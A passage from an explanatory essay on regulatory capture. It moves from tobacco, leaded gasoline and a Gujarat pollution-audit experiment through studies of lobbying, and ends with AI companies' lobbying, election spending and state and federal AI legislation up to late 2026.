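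The federal government took longer. The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2000 that Congress hadn't given it any. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a Justice Department lawsuit that the companies had violated the racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking for about 50 years. The government had sought $280 billion of their past profits, but an appeals court had already decided that she couldn't take those away. She ordered the companies to publish corrections instead, and they delayed these until 2017 by fighting over the details.

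Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco products in June 2009, 59 years after the first strong studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law. Its competitors complained that the limits on advertising and new products would protect Philip Morris's position.

The deaths caused by the delay are hard to count because many people would have smoked anyway. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed 17.7 million Americans since 1964, and that efforts to reduce it had prevented another 8 million early deaths. Starting those efforts ten years earlier would probably have saved at least hundreds of thousands more people.

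### An experiment with pollution auditors

Lead and tobacco companies paid for much of the research that the public relied on. We can't tell how much this mattered by comparing these cases with thalidomide, because the products, laws and decades were all different. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat was much better at isolating the effect of who pays.

Gujarat requires its dirtier factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, as companies do almost everywhere. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800 to carry out. Many auditors evidently made up the difference by skipping some of the measurements.

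For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a new audit system. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned about $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate earned $700.

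The engineers also checked some plants under the old system and found that the auditors there were hiding a great deal of pollution. The auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and other particles from their boilers, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

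Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that plants were within the limit in about 29 percent of readings. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants that couldn't choose their auditor, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

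The plants also became cleaner. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. For one common measure of water pollution, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per liter at plants that discharged their wastewater without further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, but it was still 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings.

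Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent where it was under one and a half times.

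The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. The bonus resembles the reward that Laffont and Tirole recommend to keep an agency from hiding what it knows. But auditors could still attract business by being lenient if they weren't randomly assigned, and nobody would know whom to reward without the repeat readings.

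Two years is also too short to learn whether factories would eventually find ways to influence the engineers. Still, the regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### What the successful checks had in common

All three American cases ended with a limit, so comparing them can't show how often an industry wins under similar conditions. The comparison can suggest why the limits came at such different times.

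| Product | Credible warning | Time until a binding limit | Who imposed it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Reports of birth defects, 1961 | None for sales; 11 months for tighter rules on testing | The FDA, then Congress | About 17 known US cases |
| Leaded gasoline | Surgeon General's conference, 1925 | 48 years | The EPA, using a power from Congress that a court upheld | A large part of 824 million lost IQ points |
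| Cigarettes | Cancer studies, 1950 | 21 years for broadcast advertising, 48 for the state settlement, 59 for federal control of the product | Congress, the states and the courts | An unknown share of 17.7 million deaths |

The power to block a product before sale probably explains most of the difference between the thalidomide case and the lead and tobacco cases. It meant that delay and uncertainty hurt Merrell, while lead and tobacco companies profited from both. But this conclusion rests only on comparing the cases, and the power clearly isn't enough by itself. The FDA could have refused the untested claim on OxyContin's label, and the Federal Aviation Administration could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but neither did. Kelsey also had colleagues who could find the flaws in a company's evidence, and she was willing to keep saying no.

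The case for independent evidence is stronger, because the Gujarat trial supports it directly. When factories stopped choosing and paying the people who measured their pollution, and somebody checked the measurements, the regulator got much more accurate information. The trial was about routine measurements, though, and the same changes are less certain to work for research on a new risk, where there may be no correct reading to check against. The lead case suggests that independence matters there too, since the industry's position weakened after outsiders began to measure lead.

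Good evidence does little unless somebody acts on it. Scientists outside the tobacco industry had shown that smoking was deadly long before Congress let the FDA regulate cigarettes. In Gujarat, the factories that cut their pollution were mostly those that could expect severe penalties. In a separate experiment there, published in 2018, the same researchers roughly doubled the number of inspections at some plants and found little effect on pollution.

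Having several bodies that can act separately also seems to help, although the evidence is again only comparative. The tobacco industry did well in Congress for decades, but that didn't protect it from state attorneys general. The EPA hesitated over lead until an environmental group took it to court. Moss and Carpenter cite a theoretical argument by Laffont and David Martimort that dividing power between regulators makes it harder for a firm to collude with them. They also describe an objection, based on the work of the political scientist Nolan McCarty, that in a very complex industry several small regulators may each understand too little and rely on the industry even more. Involving more bodies can also give opponents more places to block a regulation. The Supreme Court, for example, rejected the FDA's authority over cigarettes.

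Visible victims seem to matter more for passing laws than for enforcing them. Pictures of babies with missing limbs made it very hard to oppose the 1962 drug law, but Kelsey had been turning Merrell down for a year before she heard about the birth defects. Moss and Carpenter point to other laws that followed shocking news, such as the Superfund law on toxic waste, which Congress passed in 1980 over the chemical industry's objections after the press reported on the contaminated neighborhood of Love Canal. Smokers usually died decades after they started, and nobody could prove that leaded gasoline had lowered a particular child's IQ. This may help explain why lead and tobacco took so long to regulate. But the EPA restricted lead anyway, so an agency with broad enough power can act on statistics alone.

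Businesses sometimes wanted the limits too. Carmakers needed unleaded gasoline because lead ruins the catalytic converters they were installing to meet government emission standards. Large refiners wanted their small competitors to follow the same rules. Philip Morris expected to do well under the 2009 law. The public had much more at stake than these companies did, but the companies were better organized, as Olson would expect.

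## How often the checks held

Leaded gasoline and cigarettes are famous cases because they harmed millions of people. Hardly anybody writes about a dangerous product that an agency kept off the market, or about a captured agency that costs each customer a few dollars a year. We therefore can't use famous cases to estimate how often checks fail, though they can show how it happens.

### What famous cases leave out

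Suppose that regulators make 1,000 decisions about risky products. They get 900 right, and the industry talks them into the wrong decision on the other 100. Half of these failures end in a public disaster, while only one success in 100 becomes well known. A historian who collects the famous cases will find 50 failures and nine successes, and may conclude that regulation nearly always fails, although it worked 90 percent of the time.

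Now suppose that the industry also got its way in another 300 decisions, but the harm was too small or too scattered for anyone to notice. The true failure rate would be 40 percent, but the historian would find 50 failures and six successes, almost the same as before.

Agencies can resist lobbying or be captured without attracting much public notice. At the end of the Clinton administration, the EPA ordered refiners to cut the sulfur in gasoline by 90 percent. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) recount in *Lobbying and Policy Change* that refiners lobbied hard to soften the rule and failed, partly because carmakers had sided with environmentalists. Few people outside the industry remember it. Tabakovic and Wollmann found capture among patent examiners, but they needed about a million patent applications to show that examiners favored their future employers, and none of those patents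 would have made the news by itself.

Regulators' behavior after a famous disaster isn't typical either. Moss and Carpenter describe research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that mine safety regulators became more aggressive after highly publicized accidents.

How often the checks held also depends on whether delay counts as failure. The government eventually limited lead in gasoline, so that check held if a limit at any date counts, but failed if the limit had to come within ten years of the 1925 conference or before most of the harm. Without a deadline, nobody could say that a check had failed, because an industry that is still winning may lose later.

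### Ninety-eight issues on lobbyists' desks

Researchers can avoid much of this bias by choosing cases before they know how they end. Baumgartner and colleagues did this for lobbying in Washington between 1999 and 2002. They selected organizations randomly from the reports that lobbying organizations must file, favoring the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue to cross his or her desk. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years. Leech, who worked on the study, and Pfaff call it the only one of its kind to use randomly selected issues.

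After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it still had not changed on 58, but it had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27. Policy stayed the same on most issues, but when it changed, the change was usually significant. The share of issues with any change rose from 31 percent after two years to 41 percent after four.

Money was a poor predictor of which side won. Baumgartner and colleagues counted everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one side, whether or not they worked together. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 percent. The researchers used eight measures of resources, including members and allies in government, and the stronger side won no more than 56 percent of the time on any of them. According to a synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy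 Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

One reason is that rich groups often faced other rich groups. Only 19 of the issues had a large imbalance in resources. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on seven of these and prevented any change on six. Challengers had the advantage on the other twelve, and policy changed on five. Rich groups also recruited poorer allies. For example, telephone companies paid for the whole of an unsuccessful campaign against a federal excise tax on phone service, but asked consumer groups to join so that the public would view it more sympathetically.

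Money played a larger role in a statistical model that allowed for other influences. Defenders of existing policy had a 76 percent chance of keeping it for two years if they were fairly weak in resources (the 20th percentile), and a 94 percent chance if they were fairly strong (the 80th). The same difference in resources raised challengers' chance of winning some change from 17 to 32 percent. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and had vanished for challengers. The president's position mattered more. Defenders had an 88 percent chance of keeping a policy for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was.

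Lobbying can do harm even though the link between money and victory is weak, because existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of student loans. Banks made the loans and charged for them while the federal government guaranteed repayment, so the banks took none of the risk. Students would have paid less by borrowing directly from the government. To keep this arrangement, the banks only had to prevent a change. Congress finally stopped guaranteeing new loans in 2010.

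The same bias can protect the public once a strict rule is in place. Nobody in Congress made a serious effort to repeal the sulfur limits, for instance. New rules are more vulnerable, however. The Clinton administration issued regulations on physically demanding work after the November 2000 election, and the next Congress revoked them within months. The bias also favors the maker of a new product, because the product usually arrives before any rules for it, unless it needs approval first, as drugs do.

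The share of issues left unchanged, 58 of 98, doesn't measure how often outside checks failed, because sometimes a business wanted the change and didn't get it, and most issues had businesses on both sides. Business won nine of the 11 issues on which it opposed labor unions, and nine of the 16 on which it faced coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations.

The sample also misses some places where capture is most likely. Baumgartner and colleagues mostly interviewed people who lobbied Congress, and they acknowledge that they may have undercounted issues that only an agency or a court handled. Peltzman thinks industry's influence is most reliable inside agencies. The sample also could not include problems that no lobbyist was working on. According to a Cato Institute review, the book found that the concerns of the poor are absent from the congressional agenda.

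### Who gets the policies they want

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that appeared in national surveys between 1981 and 2002. They estimated support for each change among people with middle incomes and among the affluent, defined as those at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it and whether the government adopted it within four years.

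Gilens and Page found that the government adopted about 18 percent of proposals that one in five affluent Americans supported, and about 45 percent of those that four in five supported. The views of average citizens made almost no difference once the model accounted for the affluent and interest groups. On a common scale, the coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens. When Gilens and Page split the interest groups by type, the coefficients were 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for groups with a mass membership. They concluded that when most citizens disagree with economic elites or organized interests, the citizens generally lose.

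The affluent citizens in this study aren't the owners of large firms. Enns (2026) points out in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* that a family at the 90th percentile of income earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The result for business groups is therefore more relevant to regulatory capture than the result for affluent citizens, which has received much more attention.

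Affluent and middle-income citizens also agree most of the time. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), used the same data and found that majorities of both groups were on the same side for 89.6 percent of the proposals. Of the 185 on which they disagreed, the affluent got their way on 98 and the middle-income group on 87, a difference that could easily be chance. The affluent did somewhat better at getting new policies adopted, since the government adopted 37 percent of the proposals that only they wanted and 26 percent of those that only the middle-income group wanted.

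Gilens (2015), replying to Enns, does not think this agreement settles the matter. If officials listened only to the affluent, average citizens would still get what they wanted most of the time, but only by luck, which Gilens calls "democracy by coincidence" and considers insufficient. He also found that the affluent were twice as likely as middle-income citizens to get the policies they strongly favored. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this figure came from 5.1 percent of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

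In the 2026 article, Enns makes a more technical objection. To separate the influence of rich and poor, Gilens looked only at proposals where their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns argues that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Four invented proposals show how this can happen.

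| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 40% |

For the two proposals that the affluent like more, the chance of adoption rises by ten points when support among the poor rises by 20. The same is true of the two that the poor like more. But if we combine all four, the average chance of adoption is 40 percent whether 30, 50 or 70 percent of the poor are in favor. The poor then seem to have no influence, while the affluent seem to have a good deal.

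These numbers would look exactly the same if officials ignored the poor and every 20 points of support among the affluent added ten points to the chance of adoption. Within each pair, support rises equally in both groups, so we can't tell which group officials are following. Enns agrees that Gilens's data can't show whether officials respond more to one income group than another, but he thinks they do show that policy follows the public as a whole, even after accounting for the positions of business and mass-membership groups.

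The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether the correction changes the political conclusion much, since proposals are still more likely to pass when the affluent like them more than other people do. Enns replied that this is true even of proposals that most of the affluent oppose, so it is hard to call the pattern an advantage for them. He considers it unexplained. One possibility is that industry tends to support the same proposals.

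It is also unclear how these results fit with those of Baumgartner and colleagues. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that the positions of a few leading groups affect policy, while the total resources on each side cancel out. But Baumgartner and colleagues counted how many of *Fortune* magazine's 25 most powerful lobbying organizations were on each side, and found no relationship between that number and success. Gilens and Page had also drawn on *Fortune*'s lists. The two studies may differ because Gilens and Page sampled poll questions, which cover proposals that are already prominent, while Baumgartner and colleagues sampled the issues lobbyists work on, many of which most voters have never heard of. Olson's theory predicts that industry will do best on obscure issues, so a sample of poll questions probably understates its success.

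### Eleven cases side by side

Neither study measures how long it takes to restrain a particular firm or industry, or how much harm happens first. Individual cases can show both, though the dates are often debatable. Each delay in the table below starts with a credible warning or the weakening of a check, and ends with a binding limit or an attempt to repair the check.

| Case | Main mechanism | Years of delay | Check that finally bound | Before or after the main harm |
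|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Regulation that kept out competitors | 40 (1938–1978) | Congress, by restoring competition | After |
| Offshore drilling | Political and industry pressure for more drilling | 15 (1995–2010) | Interior Department split the agency, with doubtful effect | After |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Withheld information and delegated safety checks | 7 (2012–2019) | Foreign regulators, then the Federal Aviation Administration | After |
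| Fukushima | Lobbying of a regulator with less expertise | 6 (2006–2012) | A new regulator | After |
| OxyContin's label | Reported help with the review; reviewer later hired | 6 (1995–2001) | FDA | After misuse had spread |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Lobbying against a stronger regulator | 3 (2005–2008) | Congress and a new agency | After |
| Countrywide | Switch to another regulator | No limit in time | None before its sale in 2008 | Not applicable |
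| Morris & Dickson | Narrower emergency powers and litigation | 5 (2018–2023) | Drug Enforcement Administration | After |
| Thalidomide | Pressure on a reviewer | 0 | FDA | Before, for US sales |
| Leaded gasoline | Industry-funded research and lawsuits | 48 (1925–1973) | EPA, with support from a court | After |
| Cigarettes | Doubt about the science and lobbying of Congress | 48 (1950–1998) to 59 (1950–2009) | State lawsuits, then Congress | After |

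These cases were chosen to illustrate particular ways of weakening a check, and most of them became well known because of a disaster or scandal. The proportion that ended badly therefore doesn't show how often checks fail.

Some of the delays also depend heavily on the starting date. Boeing's is seven years if counted from the simulator test that the company apparently didn't report, but less than five months if counted from the first crash. The harm can be just as hard to date. People were already misusing OxyContin widely when the FDA changed the label, but most deaths in the opioid epidemic came later.

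### Is capture the rule or the exception?

Stigler wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", while Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is nearly everywhere but strong capture is rare. Both views allow for industry influence over almost every rule, but Stigler's leaves much less room for the public to gain.

Neither view rests on a representative sample. Stigler generalized from a few industries and some correlations, and Carpenter considers the standards of evidence in this literature "rather low". Moss and Carpenter draw on case studies, several of which found less capture than people had assumed, but scholars chose some of those cases because the accusations were famous. Moss and Carpenter also set such a strict standard of proof that the shortage of credible evidence for strong capture is only weak evidence that it is rare.

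To settle the question, researchers would need a random sample of regulations, with estimates of each one's benefit, cost and loss due to capture. If most rules lost something to capture but few lost enough to wipe out their net benefit, Moss and Carpenter would be right. If capture made most rules do more harm than good, Stigler's view would be closer to the truth.

The sample wouldn't have to be very large. If strong capture affected 10 percent of regulations, a random sample of 200 would almost always give a figure between 5 and 15 percent. Measuring the loss due to capture is much harder, because it requires working out what each rule would have been without the industry's pressure. The studies of patent examiners and alternating bank inspectors made convincing comparisons, but each covered only one kind of decision, and neither added up the costs and benefits of a whole regulation. Livermore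 and Revesz, whose proposals Moss and Carpenter describe, want the White House office that reviews regulations to encourage agencies to look back at how their old rules have worked. That would provide some of the missing figures.

An overall rate could also hide large differences between agencies. Moss and Carpenter cite Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's finding that the FDA and two other public health agencies were much more independent of the industries they regulate than the federal firearms bureau was of gun dealers. Researchers would need enough cases from each agency to compare them.

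Researchers would also have to sample rules that agencies never wrote and violations they never pursued, since corrosive capture often takes this form. No complete list of these exists, but Baumgartner and colleagues had no list of lobbying issues either, and they made one by asking lobbyists what they had been working on. Researchers could ask randomly selected inspectors and agency lawyers about the last case they considered, and find out why some of those cases were not pursued.

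## AI companies and their regulators, 2023 to 2026

As of December 2026, Congress has not put general safety duties on frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In June 2026 President Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Several states and the European Union have passed binding laws. The United States hardly has a federal AI regulator to capture, so companies have mostly tried to influence whether rules exist, who writes them and what they require.

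### What officials hear about AI

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The experts looked at a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which ones mattered most in AI. They named agenda-setting, or steering officials toward some questions and away from others, in 15 interviews. They named direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control over the information officials receive in 9.

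Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence, mainly that it would lead to weak rules or none. The counts indicate what well-placed outsiders had noticed by early 2024, but are weak evidence of how well any of these methods worked. Carpenter and Moss require anyone who alleges capture to define the public interest first. That is contentious in AI, where the experts proposed 14 different goals for regulation.

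Agenda-setting is easiest to observe in public hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and says they told stories about AI's past and future that made some kinds of regulation look sensible and others infeasible or even anti-American.

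Witnesses from an industry don't always argue for its interests. The last hearing featured four former insiders who had become critics of AI companies, and an earlier one included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who wanted strict rules. The senators also don't seem to have been persuaded to leave the industry alone. In September 2023 the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop the most advanced models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested licensing at the first hearing. Congress did not adopt the senators' proposal.

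Written comments allow a more direct test of Wagner's theory of information capture, in which companies gain control of a rule by flooding the agency with technical material. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and counted the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, universities 2.4 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of information capture through comments alone.

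That reading of the comments is fair, but it doesn't rule out much. Citations usually point to material an agency could have found itself, while a company's main advantage is in what it hasn't published, such as its own test results. The researchers excluded the reports attached to comments, which is where anyone trying to overwhelm an agency with material would probably put it. Businesses, including companies that only use AI, were also the largest group of commenters. Wagner and her colleagues found that most contact with the agency over air pollution rules took place before it asked for comments.

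### Moves between AI firms and government

Several people have moved between AI and government, a pattern known as the revolving door. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a major investor in AI, to advise the Trump White House on AI policy. Michael Kratsios served in Trump's first administration, worked for the AI company Scale AI, and returned to run the White House science office. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. The institute had signed an agreement with Anthropic in 2024 to test its models. Paul Christiano had moved the other way, becoming the institute's head of AI safety after doing research at OpenAI and then at a nonprofit.

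The venture capitalist David Sacks became the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 without leaving his investment firm. That November, The New York Times reported that he still had at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. In Europe, Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised and held shares in the French AI company Mistral while it lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models.

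These moves benefited both companies that want more regulation and investors who want less. None of them is evidence of a favor. An AI adviser makes a few large decisions that affect the whole industry, too few for the kind of comparison that exposed favoritism among patent examiners. In office, Sacks opposed most AI regulation, which fits a financial interest, an outlook shared with other investors, or a sincere belief he held before taking the job. But an official who still owns stakes has a more immediate conflict than one who might hope for a job later. The government also has a good reason to hire these people, because few others understand the technology.

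### Lobbying in Washington

Federal lobbying reports show how much companies spend but not what they get. The figures below come from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026); Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report; *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, October 2026); and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

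| Period in 2026 | Who | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations | $20 million |
| January to June | OpenAI | $2.22 million |
| January to June | Anthropic | $3.53 million |
| January to June | Microsoft | about $5 million |
| January to June | Google | about $6.5 million |
| July to September | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | about $7.5 million |
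| July to September | Meta | $5.9 million |

OpenAI's lobbying spending almost doubled in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's nearly tripled. The two companies spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter, which Stan (2026) calls a record in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Together with the chipmaker Nvidia, they spent 22 percent more in the third quarter than in the second. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years.

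The newer companies' lobbying spending is growing quickly from a low base. Meta spent slightly more in three months than OpenAI and Anthropic together did in six. These sums are also tiny for such companies, which is another example of Tullock's puzzle of low spending. In August, Anthropic was bringing in revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, so its lobbying in the first half of 2026 cost about half an hour's revenue.

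The totals also combine companies that want different things. Anthropic has backed several laws that other companies opposed, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the current session, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. If these bills fare like the energy bills Kang studied, most would fail even if nobody lobbied against them.

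### The super PACs

Two networks of super PACs spend most of the AI industry's election money, and they disagree about regulation. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

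*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not use the money for elections. The condition matters less than it may appear to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and ask other donors to pay for campaigns. Brockman and his wife gave their own money, not OpenAI's, but officials deciding how to treat OpenAI will still know that its president paid for the advertisements.

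Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 2026) reported that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups affiliated with the industry. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and cryptocurrency super PACs spent about $170 million. News reports often give the combined total of $250 million, so readers can easily mistake cryptocurrency's results for AI's.

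The biggest fight over AI was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, finished second. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for both sides, $21.3 million.

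Bores was an obvious target for an industry that wanted legislators to take its threats seriously. But he lost despite having far more money behind him than against him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore removed an opponent but did not gain an ally. Legislators elsewhere who are considering similar bills may still notice that Bores attracted $8 million in opposition spending.

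Both networks became more cautious after that. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge's sources thought the groups had realized how much voters disliked AI, particularly the data centers being built to run it.

### The midterm results

By the morning after the November 2026 election, 12 competitive races had a declared winner, and the side that AI and cryptocurrency groups supported had lost nine of them. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that the groups had spent $74.7 million on the losers in these races and $28.3 million on the winners.

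Ohio's Senate race accounts for most of that. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Excluding Ohio, the winners received more than twice as much money as the losers.

AI money did badly even on its own, although the sums were much smaller. In the races White lists, AI groups spent about $7 million on candidates who lost and less than $2 million on candidates who won. More than half of the $7 million was spent on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's network backed her. Public First's failures included $960,000 spent in the primary for an Alabama Republican who then lost in November. It had more success in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican incumbent who lost.

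A spokesman for Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only ten of the 18 competitive races. Public First, which is itself partly an AI industry group, called the election results a crushing blow to the AI industry's efforts against regulation. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

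The money may still have had an effect. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Many of the losing candidates were Republicans, who might have lost by more without the help. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. An industry has little hope of winning unnoticed on a subject this prominent, though Olson would expect it to do so on obscure ones. Spending on safe seats may also be useful, since legislators who were certain to win can still be grateful for the support.

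### State laws

California nearly enacted the first strict American law on frontier AI in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it, partly by barring the state from penalizing a company before a disaster had occurred. After legislators made some of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

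The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that it regulated large models even when people used them for harmless purposes, and ignored smaller ones that might be dangerous. Most of the large companies had lobbied for a veto, but so had several Democratic members of Congress and some academics, and Newsom's objection is reasonable. Although the opponents had lost in both chambers, they could still block the bill by persuading the governor, an advantage that defenders of the status quo usually have.

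Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state (normally within 15 days), and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI had asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or the European Union.

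New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The largest fine for repeated violations fell from $30 million to $3 million, but companies still have to report incidents within 72 hours. The industry had lobbied against the original version. Hochul said the changes were meant to give companies similar rules in both states, which also explains most of them. Illinois has since adopted a frontier safety law as well.

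Industry pressure probably helped weaken these laws, but it didn't prevent them. California now requires large AI companies to publish information about their safety plans, which they did not have to do in 2024.

### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. Large technology companies lobbied for the moratorium, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the New York Times. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing it from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, who had co-sponsored the House version of the 2016 drug enforcement law, proposed the amendment after abandoning a compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years.

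The moratorium had more support than the lopsided vote suggests, because many senators joined the winning side after the compromise collapsed. Republicans tried again within months. In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported in November that they were seeking support for new language. Congress left that language out of the annual defense bill.

Trump then tried to do some of this without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July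 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state laws in this way.

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law mainly about giving people notice. The privacy group said the new version had lost many important safety and testing requirements. This is one of the better candidates for corrosive capture in AI, since a rule became weaker after a company challenged it. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the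 state had already postponed it once, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a change he wanted.

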